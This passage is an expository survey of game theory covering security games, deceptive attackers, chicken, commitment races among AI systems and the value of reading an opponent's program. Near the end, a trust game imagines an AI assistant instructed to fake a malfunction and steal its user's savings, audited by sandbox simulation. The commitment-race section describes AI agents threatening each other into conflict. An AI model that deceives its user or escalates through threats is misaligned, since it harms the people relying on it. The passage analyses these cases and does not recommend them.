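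Now suppose that on strong days the police put one unit in plain clothes. The attacker sees one unit every day and can't tell strong days from weak ones. Attacking A or B is worth 6 on a weak day and nothing on a strong day, when the police cover both. The average of 3 is still better than the 2 at C, so the attacker keeps going to A or B. The police now expect 0 instead of −1.5 on strong days, and still −6 on weak ones.

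Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, secrecy never does worse than open commitment. But this result depends on the payoffs. If the police gain 8 from catching someone in district C, and nothing else changes, they get 0.5 on strong days by being open and still get 0 by being secretive. They now want to lure the attacker to C, which requires the attacker to know how well they are guarding A and B.

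The day's posts can also leak in part. According to Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, all the deployed systems assumed that attackers see none of them, although someone approaching a target may well notice whether it has a guard. In their example, two guards protect four targets in a zero-sum game. The best coverage probabilities are 2/3 for targets 1 and 2 and 1/3 for targets 3 and 4, which gives the defender 0. If the attacker finds out whether target 1 has a guard before choosing, the result depends on how the defender combines the posts:

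| Schedule | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 on two-thirds of days, 3 and 4 on the rest | −4/3 |
| The same coverage, spread over all six pairs of targets | −8/9 |
| Target 1 every day; the second guard at 2, 3 or 4 with probability 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9 | −1/3 |

Under the first schedule, an attacker who looks at target 1 learns where both guards are. Under the second, the attacker learns less. The third is the best possible because target 1 always has a guard, so looking at it reveals nothing new. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method for large cases. As a shortcut, *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) recommends calculating the coverage as if nothing would leak, then using the most random schedule that produces it.

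Hiding everything isn't always best, however. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, describe a ranger protecting two rhinos. Each day the rhinos graze on either the two hill pastures or the two lowland ones, with one rhino on each pasture. The ranger knows from their radio tags which pair they are using, and guards one pasture of that pair at random. A poacher knows only that they use the lowlands slightly more often, say on 55% of days. His payoff is 2 for a kill, −1 for being caught and −0.5 for a trip to an empty pasture. The ranger loses 10 if he kills a rhino. If she tells him nothing, his average payoff from a trip to the lowlands is 0.05, so he goes every day and her expected loss is 2.75 a day.

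The ranger does better by truthfully announcing "lowlands" on 10 days out of 100 and giving the same vague message on the other 90. Those 90 days are split evenly between hills and lowlands, so a trip gains the poacher nothing on average and he stays at home (she can tilt the odds slightly to make sure). On the 10 days when she announces "lowlands", he comes and she expects to lose 5 a day, so her average loss over all 100 days falls to 0.5 a day. The poacher has no reason to ignore her messages, even though he knows how she chooses them.

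Some of the announcements can even be false. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) consider a defender with slightly too few air marshals to deter an attack. With 9 marshals for 20 flights, each flight has one with probability 0.45. An attacker gains 1 on an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one, so the expected gain from attacking is 0.1. The defender loses 2 if the attacked flight is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded, for an expected payoff of −0.65. Suppose that captains now announce a marshal on every guarded flight and on 9 out of 11 unguarded ones. Half of the announcements are true, which is just enough to deter an attack on a flight with an announcement. The attacker therefore attacks only if there is no announcement, which is the case on one flight in ten, and the defender's expected payoff rises to −0.2.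 This works only if the defender sticks to the rule and the attacker has no other way of telling whether a marshal is on board.

Neither the ranger's method nor the captains' would help the defender in a zero-sum game. The attacker would stay away willingly only if that were at least as good for the attacker as attacking, which would make it no better for the defender. In simulations by Rabinovich and colleagues, disclosure helped the defender more when the two sides' interests were less directly opposed. Guo and colleagues found that secrecy did best in games close to zero-sum.

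### Attackers who fake their preferences

To choose the best policy to announce, a defender needs to know what the attacker wants. Some algorithms learn this by trying out policies and observing which targets the attacker chooses. An attacker who knows about the algorithm can exploit it by acting as if they had different preferences.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one guard protects two targets, A and B, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. The defender loses 1 if either is successfully attacked. Against an honest attacker, the defender learns to guard A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker then attacks A, with an expected payoff of 3/4 for the attacker and −1/4 for the defender. If the attacker acts as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target with probability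 1/2. The attacker still attacks A, but the attacker's expected payoff rises to 3/2 and the defender's falls to −1/2.

The fake preferences make the game look zero-sum to the defender. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to choose the maximin policy, which is safest against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated this policy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gained nothing from learning.

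Their remedy is to change how the defender acts on what it learns. Suppose that whenever it learns that equal coverage is best, it guards B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5. An attacker who really valued the two targets equally would now choose B, so the impostor must do the same to keep up the pretence. Its payoff is then only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get from being honest. The defender can announce this adjustment in advance because it makes the lie unprofitable and doesn't depend on concealing the learning rule.

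Designing such a rule for leader-follower games in general is much harder. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) show that even getting reasonably close to the best rule is NP-hard. They also show that the leader sometimes benefits from the follower's deception. In a prisoner's dilemma where the leader commits first, an honest follower would defect whatever the leader did, so the leader defects too and both get −2. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating and both get −1. This outcome requires the follower to maintain the pretence by cooperating too, since defecting would give it 0 and the leader −3.

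## Chicken: why a program that adapts to its opponent gives way

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins. If both go straight they crash, which is much worse for each of them than losing. The airport defenders in the previous section did well by committing first against an attacker who would respond. In chicken, the side that responds can do much worse than the side that commits first.

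The same payoffs apply throughout this section, with the row player's first:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each goes straight with probability 0.1, so they crash in one meeting out of a hundred. A driver who faces such an opponent expects −0.1 from swerving and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 from going straight, and so has no reason to change.

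### Known to be responsive

A responsive program bases its action on what it reads or predicts about the other player. In chicken, the simplest kind predicts the opponent's action and does the opposite, which is the best response. Language models can already write responsive programs. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models submit code for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and another game, the models wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

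Suppose the program meets a driver who goes straight with probability 0.1 and doesn't know what he is facing. If the program can predict each of his choices, it goes straight the 90% of the time he swerves and swerves the rest of the time. It earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while a driver who couldn't predict his choices would earn −0.1. But if he reads the program, he can go straight every time, and it will swerve and earn −1 each time.

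A program that always goes straight has the opposite experience:

| Program | Payoff if the opponent doesn't know the program | Payoff if the opponent has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts and best-responds | 0.8 | −1 |
| Always goes straight | −0.1 | 1 |

The ability to predict its opponent helps a program as long as nobody knows about it. Being seen to be responsive lowers the adaptive program's payoff by 1.8, while being seen to be stubborn raises the other program's payoff by 1.1.

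Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), considers an omniscient player, one who foresees the opponent's choice perfectly. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In chicken and five of the others, the ordinary player gets his best outcome and the omniscient player an inferior one, provided the ordinary player knows that the opponent is omniscient. Brams proposes changing the rules so that the players can keep moving and countermoving after their first choices. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) points out that omniscience does protect a player from the paradox of altruism, in which players who each try to do the best for the others all end up worse off.

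A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* imagines playing chicken with God. If you commit to going straight, God foresees it and has to swerve.

Paying a player to predict its opponent can leave that player worse off. In the 2023 model of Kovařík and colleagues, a player who simulates the other best-responds to the action the other's strategy has produced. If someone subsidises simulation, simulating is better than any fixed action, so the simulator always does it. The other player then effectively moves first, and in chicken the first mover goes straight. With a subsidy of 0.1, the simulator ends up with −0.9. Without the subsidy, it would get 1 in the equilibrium that favours it, −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium and −1 in the equilibrium that favours the other player. The subsidy removes the first two, so it harms the simulator only if the players would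 otherwise have played one of those.

Without a subsidy, the reader's favourite equilibrium survives even if simulation is free. A reader who already expects the other driver to swerve has nothing to learn by checking, and can simply go straight. The mixed equilibrium survives only if simulation costs at least 0.9, because that is how much a prediction is worth against a driver who goes straight 10% of the time. So it is the fixed habit of looking before choosing that guarantees a defeat in chicken. (In some other games, the mere option of reading can hurt the reader too.)

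### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general principle in the 1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he hit on it in graduate school while reading reviews of a book he hadn't read, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which founded game theory.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asks which driver backs up when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver backs up if he thinks the other won't, and both are reasoning this way, so logic alone doesn't settle it. A driver can settle it with a tactic that gives up some of his own freedom of choice because, in Schelling's words, the "power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

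His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this and could hold out for nearly all of it. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. If the seller can see the bet, the best she can do is accept $16,000. If she can't see it, the bet makes him unwilling to pay more without giving her a reason to accept less.

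The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would collect nothing from a sale at that price, so it has good reason to agree. Schelling concludes that contracts of this kind often just move the negotiation to someone else, and work best when that person is hard to reach. Similarly, if the owner of a program that always goes straight can replace it at the last moment, a determined opponent will negotiate with the owner.

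*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes commitment as a way to get the first move in a game where moving first is an advantage. One of its examples is a driver who intimidates another by going too fast to stop in time. It also points out that a commitment needn't be absolute, because a player can instead attach a large enough penalty to backing down. In the chicken table, a driver whose opponent goes straight loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. A penalty for swerving therefore has to exceed 9 before the opponent will believe that the driver will go straight regardless. With a smaller penalty, the driver would still lose less by swerving than by crashing.

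If both sides can bind themselves and each knows the other's reservation price, the first firm offer wins. Schelling then supposes that they bargain by letter, and that a letter binds its writer when it is signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives. If their demands are incompatible, they cannot make a sale, although both would have preferred one.

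Under these conditions, a player can benefit from being unable to learn of his opponent's commitment. If everyone knows that a bargainer can't receive messages, nobody can deter him by committing first. A blindfold protects a driver in the same way, since the other driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if nobody sees him do it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they are back in the ordinary game. But a blindfold also commits the driver to act on what he believed when he put it on, so he will crash if he has decided to go straight and the other driver has already thrown out the wheel.

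### Two programs that predict each other

When two predict-and-respond programs meet, neither reaches an answer. The first runs the second to find out what it will do, the second runs the first, and so on forever. If the programs are identical and use no randomness, there is also no correct answer to reach, because they must take the same action and each is supposed to do the opposite of the other.

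A way of breaking the loop that works in one game can fail badly in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, Oesterheld's program from the first section avoids the loop by occasionally cooperating without simulating its opponent. An equivalent program for chicken would swerve without simulating 1% of the time, and otherwise run the opponent's program and do the opposite. Two copies with independent random bits always finish. But the chain of simulations ends after a random number of steps, and each step reverses the answer, so each copy goes straight almost half the time. The copies crash in nearly a quarter of their meetings and average about −2.5 each, far worse than the −0.1 for drivers who can't read each other's programs.

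Two programs could do better by using a shared coin toss to decide which of them goes straight. They would never crash, each would earn 0 on average, and neither would gain by disobeying. But this only works if both programs obey the toss. A program that always goes straight ignores it, and a best-responder will then give way whatever the result.

This outcome can still occur when both programs can read each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of a game remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that plays their equilibrium action regardless of the opponent's code. "Always straight" against "always swerve" is therefore still an equilibrium.

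Programs that look for proofs about each other can avoid the endless loop. *Modal Chicken* defines four such agents as logical formulas, including SwerveBot, which always swerves, and NerveBot, which never does. A third, CarefulBot, is meant to swerve exactly when its opponent doesn't, but it has to rely on proofs, so in effect it goes straight only if it can prove that the opponent will swerve. When CarefulBot plays a copy of itself, a proof that the copy swerves would make both go straight, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system contains no such proof, so both swerve.

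AstuteBot takes the opponent's reasoning into account. It goes straight if it can prove two things: that the opponent would be able to prove that it is going straight, and that this would make the opponent swerve. To do so it uses a stronger proof system, with extra axioms stating that the weaker systems are consistent. With the payoffs from the chicken table, the agents earn:

| Agent | Against SwerveBot | Against NerveBot | Against CarefulBot | Against AstuteBot |
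|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarefulBot | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| AstuteBot | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The post presents its proofs as uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. CarefulBot draws with itself and loses to any program that can prove CarefulBot will give way. AstuteBot exploits CarefulBot but loses to NerveBot, which doesn't reason at all.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), worries that advanced AI systems could get into something like Schelling's exchange of letters. He considers agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat. It therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

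An agent can learn about another's commitment just by thinking about what the other is likely to do, so a commitment can come "before" another agent's decision without being made earlier in time. Once an agent has worked out the other's commitment, it will adapt to it. An agent that stopped thinking early and committed has nothing to adapt to. So each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows very little, which is a bad time to make irreversible decisions.

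The chicken table shows how this can go wrong. Going straight is better for a driver who thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other will go straight. Suppose two drivers each start out believing the chance is 5%. Each expects 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving. If both commit to going straight without looking any further, both get −10.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair division, so they disagree slightly about which demands are reasonable. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up at war. He doesn't claim that this outcome is likely, only that the stakes are high enough that the problem deserves much more thought.

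Some people have hoped that sufficiently advanced agents would avoid such races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if it would now prefer to do something else. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads he asks you for $100, and on tails he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. An updateless agent therefore pays even after the coin lands heads, when most agents would keep their $100.

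Martín Soto, who has worked on formal versions of updatelessness, argues that this steadiness doesn't solve the bullied driver's problem. If an agent lets its action depend on what it learns about the opponent, the opponent can use this to control it, but otherwise the agent can't get out of the way of someone who really is going straight. An updateless agent has to make this trade-off using its starting beliefs, and the two agents who began at 5% show what can happen when those beliefs are wrong.

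Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't help either, because that decision would itself depend on the facts, and the opponent could exploit it in the same way. Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove the difficulty, just as a machine that gets better at Go finds it easier to beat humans but not copies of itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can always respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but argues that the past self still has to pick the response, and that agents with different starting beliefs may pick responses that clash.

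### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a sound agent would reward whoever commits first. He considers two people dividing $10, where he thinks $5 each is fair. If one demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so demanding $6 is no better than asking for half, however early the demander committed.

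A program for chicken can use the same method. It swerves against an opponent that will swerve, so both get 0. If it determines that the opponent will go straight, it also goes straight with some probability q, and the opponent's expected payoff is (1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 = 1 − 11q. This is negative if q is above 1/11 (about 9%).

| Answer to a known "straight" | Opponent's payoff | Program's payoff |
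|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 1 | −1 |
| Go straight with probability 1/11 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Always go straight | −10 | −10 |

When q is just above 1/11, an opponent who reads the program before choosing does slightly better by being peaceful than by demanding. The program loses only when it meets an opponent who has already committed to demanding, or who demands because they never read the program. It then gets about −1.8, instead of the −1 it would have got by giving way.

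A program that always gives way earns −1 against every opponent that reads it. A program that refuses to give way with probability 1/11 averages −1.8 against opponents committed to never giving way, and 0 against opponents that read it and adjust. The second program does better on average as long as committed opponents make up less than 55% of those it meets.

A worse crash doesn't lower the program's expected payoff under the rule by much. If a crash gave each driver −1,000 instead of −10, refusing to give way once in about 1,000 meetings would be enough, and the program's expected payoff against a committed opponent would be about −2. As long as a crash is equally bad for both drivers, this is always less than 1 below the payoff from giving way.

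The program does need to know how much the opponent would lose in a crash. If the opponent would lose only 5, a refusal rate of 1/11 gives the opponent an expected profit of about 0.45 from going straight. The correct rate would be 1/6. An opponent can therefore gain by overstating its loss from a crash, much as the attackers in the previous section gained by faking their preferences.

A more basic objection is that refusing is never the best response at the moment when it is called for. Once the program knows that the other driver is going straight, swerving is worth −1 and any chance of going straight makes things worse. An agent that reconsiders at that point will swerve, and an opponent who has read its code will know this. So the program has to bind itself to the refusal in advance, and the opponent has to find out before making its own commitment. The remedy for commitment races is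 itself a commitment that works best when it comes first. (It also falls outside the model of Kovařík and colleagues, whose readers always best-respond. They acknowledge that this limits their results.)

The agents may also disagree about what is fair. In chicken with symmetric payoffs, a payoff of 0 each is an obvious standard, but few real disputes have such an obvious one. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replied to Yudkowsky that he didn't know how to turn the answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was an underlying problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

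Kokotajlo accepts that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. He is less sure about the agents people will build, because the standard theories an engineer would use recommend best-responding. He also notes that the incentives can reverse. The more agents resist exploitation, the less anyone gains by trying it, and a bully among them mostly gets into damaging fights.

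### Delaying the commitment

Another approach is to leave the agents as they are and change how they make commitments. Suppose they use a public registry that records the time of each commitment and makes it binding only after a minute. Until then, the agent that made the commitment can withdraw it.

At second 1, Alice registers a commitment to go straight. At second 2, Bob, who hasn't seen hers yet, registers the same commitment. In ordinary chicken they would now crash. With the registry, each submits a sealed final decision before the minute is up on whether to keep the commitment. Because Bob registered later, the rules let him make his decision depend on Alice's, but she can't make hers depend on his. He writes that he'll withdraw his commitment if she doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps hers, so his lapses and he swerves. Alice gets 1 and Bob gets −1, instead of −10 each.

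The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise Alice could reveal hers early to put pressure on Bob, and they would start a new race to reveal first. The remaining time also lets them look for a better arrangement. Bob could offer to pay Alice a little more than her victory is worth to her if they both stop, which would suit him if he had a lot to lose by swerving.

Alice still wins because she was quicker, so the registry keeps the race but makes a tie much less dangerous. It gives Bob a safe way to yield and a shared expectation that the later party should, but it doesn't force him to. He might go straight on purpose despite being second, if he has many more opponents to meet and wants them to know that he doesn't swerve. The registry also works only if agents can't easily commit themselves somewhere else. Alice might tell a trusted intermediary her final decision and have it submit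 the sealed copy, which would make her announcement believable before the deadline.

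## When being able to read the other player hurts the reader

According to a basic theorem of decision theory, free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off on average. The statistician Leonard Savage reasoned that a person who learns something can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. I. J. Good later put the argument into mathematical form, and Wheeler sets out its assumptions in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: the information is free, and the person updates on it by the usual rules of probability, keeps the same preferences and then picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

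Suppose a player picks a row in this table while a machine picks the column by tossing a fair coin. The player gets the first number in the cell, and the second doesn't matter yet.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without seeing the column, the player expects 0.5 from Up and 1 from Down. A player who sees it first can answer Left with Down and Right with Up, and expects 1.5. If the machine always picked Left, the player would get 2 with or without looking.

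The proof assumes that the machine behaves the same whether or not anyone looks. But a player who knows you'll see their move may choose a different one, and you can't ignore the move once you've seen it.

### The commitment game

Now a second player picks the column and receives the second number. Kovařík and colleagues call this the commitment game in their 2023 paper. The column player gets one more from Left than from Right in either row, so it picks Left. The row player's best response is Down, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. Because this is the only equilibrium, a favorable starting equilibrium can't explain the reader's loss, as it could in chicken.

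If the row player is sure to read the column player's action before choosing, the column player now gets 1 from Left, because the row player responds with Down, and 2 from Right, because the row player responds with Up. So the column player picks Right, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2. If the row player then ignored the information and played Down, it would get 0.

The game is Conitzer's four-cell game from the first section, seen from the follower's side, except that the follower gets 2 instead of 1 when neither player commits.

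Right is better than Left for the column player only if the chance that the row player reads the column player is above one half. Right gives the column player 1 more than Left if the row player reads and 1 less if not, whichever row the row player picks. A row player whose software reads the opponent in 40% of games therefore keeps its payoff of 2, while one whose software does so in 60% of games gets 1.

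As in chicken, the reader's preferred equilibrium still exists if reading is free but optional, but even rare mistakes can eliminate it. If there is any chance that the column player picks Right by mistake, reading is slightly better than not reading, so the row player always reads, and the column player then switches to Right on purpose. Game theorists call an equilibrium trembling-hand perfect if it survives rare mistakes of this kind. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when reading is free and the reader has no single action that is best against everything, the reader always reads in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

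A subsidy removes the original equilibrium, as it does in chicken, and with a subsidy of 0.1 the row player gets 1.1. A charge of 0.1 makes the original equilibrium more robust but doesn't rule out a bad one. In the bad equilibrium, the row player reads half the time and otherwise plays Up, the column player picks Right 95% of the time, and the row player gets 0.95.

The row player does even worse if it can read the column player's policy but not the action drawn from it. The column player can then commit to playing Left with probability just under 1/3. Up is still the row player's best response, but it now gives the row player only about 2/3, while the column player gets about 2⅓. The row player can't do worse than this, because playing Up with probability 2/3 guarantees it 2/3 against any opponent.

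### Knowing and being known to know

A player can also lose by learning a fact about the world instead of the opponent's action. Wheeler discusses an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne with two equally likely states of the world. Player 1 picks Top or Bottom, and player 2 picks Left, Middle or Right. One of Middle and Right is a winning action for player 2 and the other is worthless, depending on the state. With one parameter of the example set to 1/3, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

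| | Left | Winning action | Worthless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, player 2 can only guess which action wins. A guess gets 1.5 on average against Bottom, while Left gets 2, and a guess also gets less than Left against Top. So player 2 picks Left, player 1 picks Bottom, and both get 2.

If player 2 knows the state, her best choice is the winning action whatever player 1 does. Player 1 would then get nothing from Bottom, so he picks Top if he knows that she knows the state. Both players get 1, which is half what player 2 would get if she didn't know the state.

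Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, adds a version in which player 2 learns the state secretly. Player 1 still picks Bottom, and player 2 gets 3. In the remaining case, player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 knows the state, so he picks Top. Player 2's best choice is then Left, which gives her 2/3.

| Player 2's payoff | Player 1 thinks she doesn't know | Player 1 thinks she knows |
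|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the state | 2 | 2/3 |
| She knows the state | 3 | 1 |

Player 2 is better off knowing, whatever player 1 believes. She loses only because his belief changes too. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two different games. He embeds both situations in one larger game, in which players may be uncertain about who knows what, and proves that if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. Savage's argument therefore holds in games, provided that the other players don't learn about the new information.

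But this makes ignorance hard to prove. If player 1 believes that player 2 doesn't know the state, player 2 can gain 1 by looking, so player 1 has little reason to believe her when she says she hasn't. She needs some way to show that she can't look. The row player in the commitment game has less trouble being believed, because it gains nothing by reading an opponent who plays Left and so has no motive to break a promise not to read.

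Liu also describes an exception to the rule about secret information. Some players can only assign an event a range of probabilities, and they choose the option with the best worst case. Learning something can widen that range, so such a player may prefer not to learn it even if nobody else would find out. Wheeler argues that these imprecise probabilities undermine Good's theorem for lone decision-makers as well.

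### Where information is safe

Learning more can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, even if the opponent knows about it, because the player can ignore the information and still guarantee its original equilibrium payoff. In the commitment game, the row player's equilibrium payoff was 2 but it could guarantee only 2/3, so learning more could hurt it.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extends a theorem by Pęski that identifies which changes in information are good for a player in every zero-sum game. In the simplest case, where the errors in the two players' observations are independent, the player must be able to recreate its old information by adding noise to the new, and the opponent must be able to recreate its new information by adding noise to the old. Roughly, this means the player knows at least as much as before and the opponent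 knows no more.

Reading the opponent may still gain a player less than it hoped. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, let one player buy a chance of learning the opponent's action. In their first, zero-sum example, the buyer wins 1 if both pick the first action, 2 if both pick the second, and nothing otherwise. Without information for sale, the opponent picks the first action two-thirds of the time and the buyer expects 2/3. If the opponent kept to this, a buyer who always saw the opponent's action would expect 4/3. But as the information gets cheaper, the opponent picks the safer first action more often, and even free information raises the buyer's payoff only to 1. *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, a laboratory study of repeated zero-sum games, also found that the value of information was never negative, but that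 it shrank as the number of rounds grew, since a player who uses private information gradually reveals it.

Some games that aren't zero-sum are safe too. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) prove that everyone benefits from more information if, once they have it, a single combination of payoffs is best for all of them. Conversely, they prove that for any range of feasible payoffs without such a combination, some game with those payoffs has a player who prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. So a designer who knows only which payoffs are feasible can't rule out harm from information unless one combination is best for everyone.

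Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell an example of Bassan and colleagues in which information hurts everyone. Two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other and out loud. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the colour that the first didn't, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. The result is the same if only the first player has seen it and the second knows this, because the second then copies the first. (Public news can do similar damage to insurance, which depends on people not yet knowing who will suffer the loss.)

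### Readers who make mistakes

All these examples assume that a reader never misreads. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in the follower's observation can eliminate the leader's advantage. Suppose that in the commitment game the row player sees the column player's action correctly 99% of the time. If the row player is certain that the column player has chosen Right, it will treat Left as a misreading whenever it sees it, and play Up regardless. But then the column player can switch to Left and get 3 instead of 2. So Right and Up can't be an equilibrium. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is the original Left and Down, so a 1% error rate seems to restore everything the reader lost by reading perfectly.

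In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They prove that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the commitment game with 1% noise, the column player picks Right about 99.5% of the time. When the row player sees Left, there is a one-third chance that the column player actually picked it, which makes Up and Down equally good. After seeing Left, the row player picks Down 51% of the time, just often enough to keep the column player from switching to Left. The row player's expected payoff is 0.995, about as bad as with perfect reading.

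Later work supports this reply for wider classes of games. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation is always close to an equilibrium of the game with slight noise. In *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026), two firms choose their output one after the other, and the first keeps its advantage if the second's error in observing the first's output always stays within narrow enough limits.

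Since the noisy game has both kinds of equilibrium, the result may depend on how the players learn. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared several models of learning in a game with the same payoffs as Conitzer's four-cell game. In most of them, the players could settle on the outcome without a leader's advantage, and this was often the only long-run result. The leader's preferred outcome was the only long-run result in just one model, in which players continuously move towards the best response to everyone else's current play. Oechssler and Schlag consider that model's assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

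Players in a laboratory experiment nevertheless moved towards the leader's preferred outcome. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game in which being able to see the leader's choice hurts the follower. If the follower couldn't see it, the leader would earn 3.20 German marks in equilibrium and the follower 4.80. If the leader commits successfully, the leader earns 4.80 and the follower 2.40. Each version of the experiment had 20 leaders, who met a different follower in each of five rounds.

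| Error rate | Leaders who chose to commit, round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Huck and Müller attribute the lack of any rise in the error-free version mostly to boredom, since the players understood the game by the second round and some began to vary their choices for the sake of it. At a 10% error rate, half the pairs started at the outcome Bagwell predicted, but more leaders committed as they gained experience. At a 1% error rate, 18 of the 20 followers in the last round gave way to a leader who had committed, and took the 2.40.

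## A trust game in which one side can inspect the other

In the previous section, the player who could read the other lost because the other changed its behaviour once it expected to be read. When a lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal, the same change can benefit both sides. Kovařík and colleagues hoped to find this effect when they built their 2023 model.

In the model, one player can pay a fixed simulation cost to run the other's program before choosing an action. The simulation reveals the outcome of the program's random draw, and the first player then best-responds. The program can't detect that it has been simulated, or at least can't react to it. Its owner knows the simulation cost but has to choose the program without knowing whether the first player will pay it.

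### Alice's savings

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
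| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d, so she walks out if d is above 1/5. If she trusted Bobble, it would earn more by defecting, so in every equilibrium she walks out and both get 0.

Now Bobble shares part of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox. An arrangement where Alice always checks and Bobble always cooperates isn't stable. If Bobble were sure to cooperate, Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting it without checking, and then Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium with trade, each side randomises with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

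Bobble gets 25 from cooperating, whether or not Alice checks. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts it blindly and 0 when she checks, because she then walks out. The two options are equally good for Bobble if she trusts it blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6. So she checks with probability 5/6.

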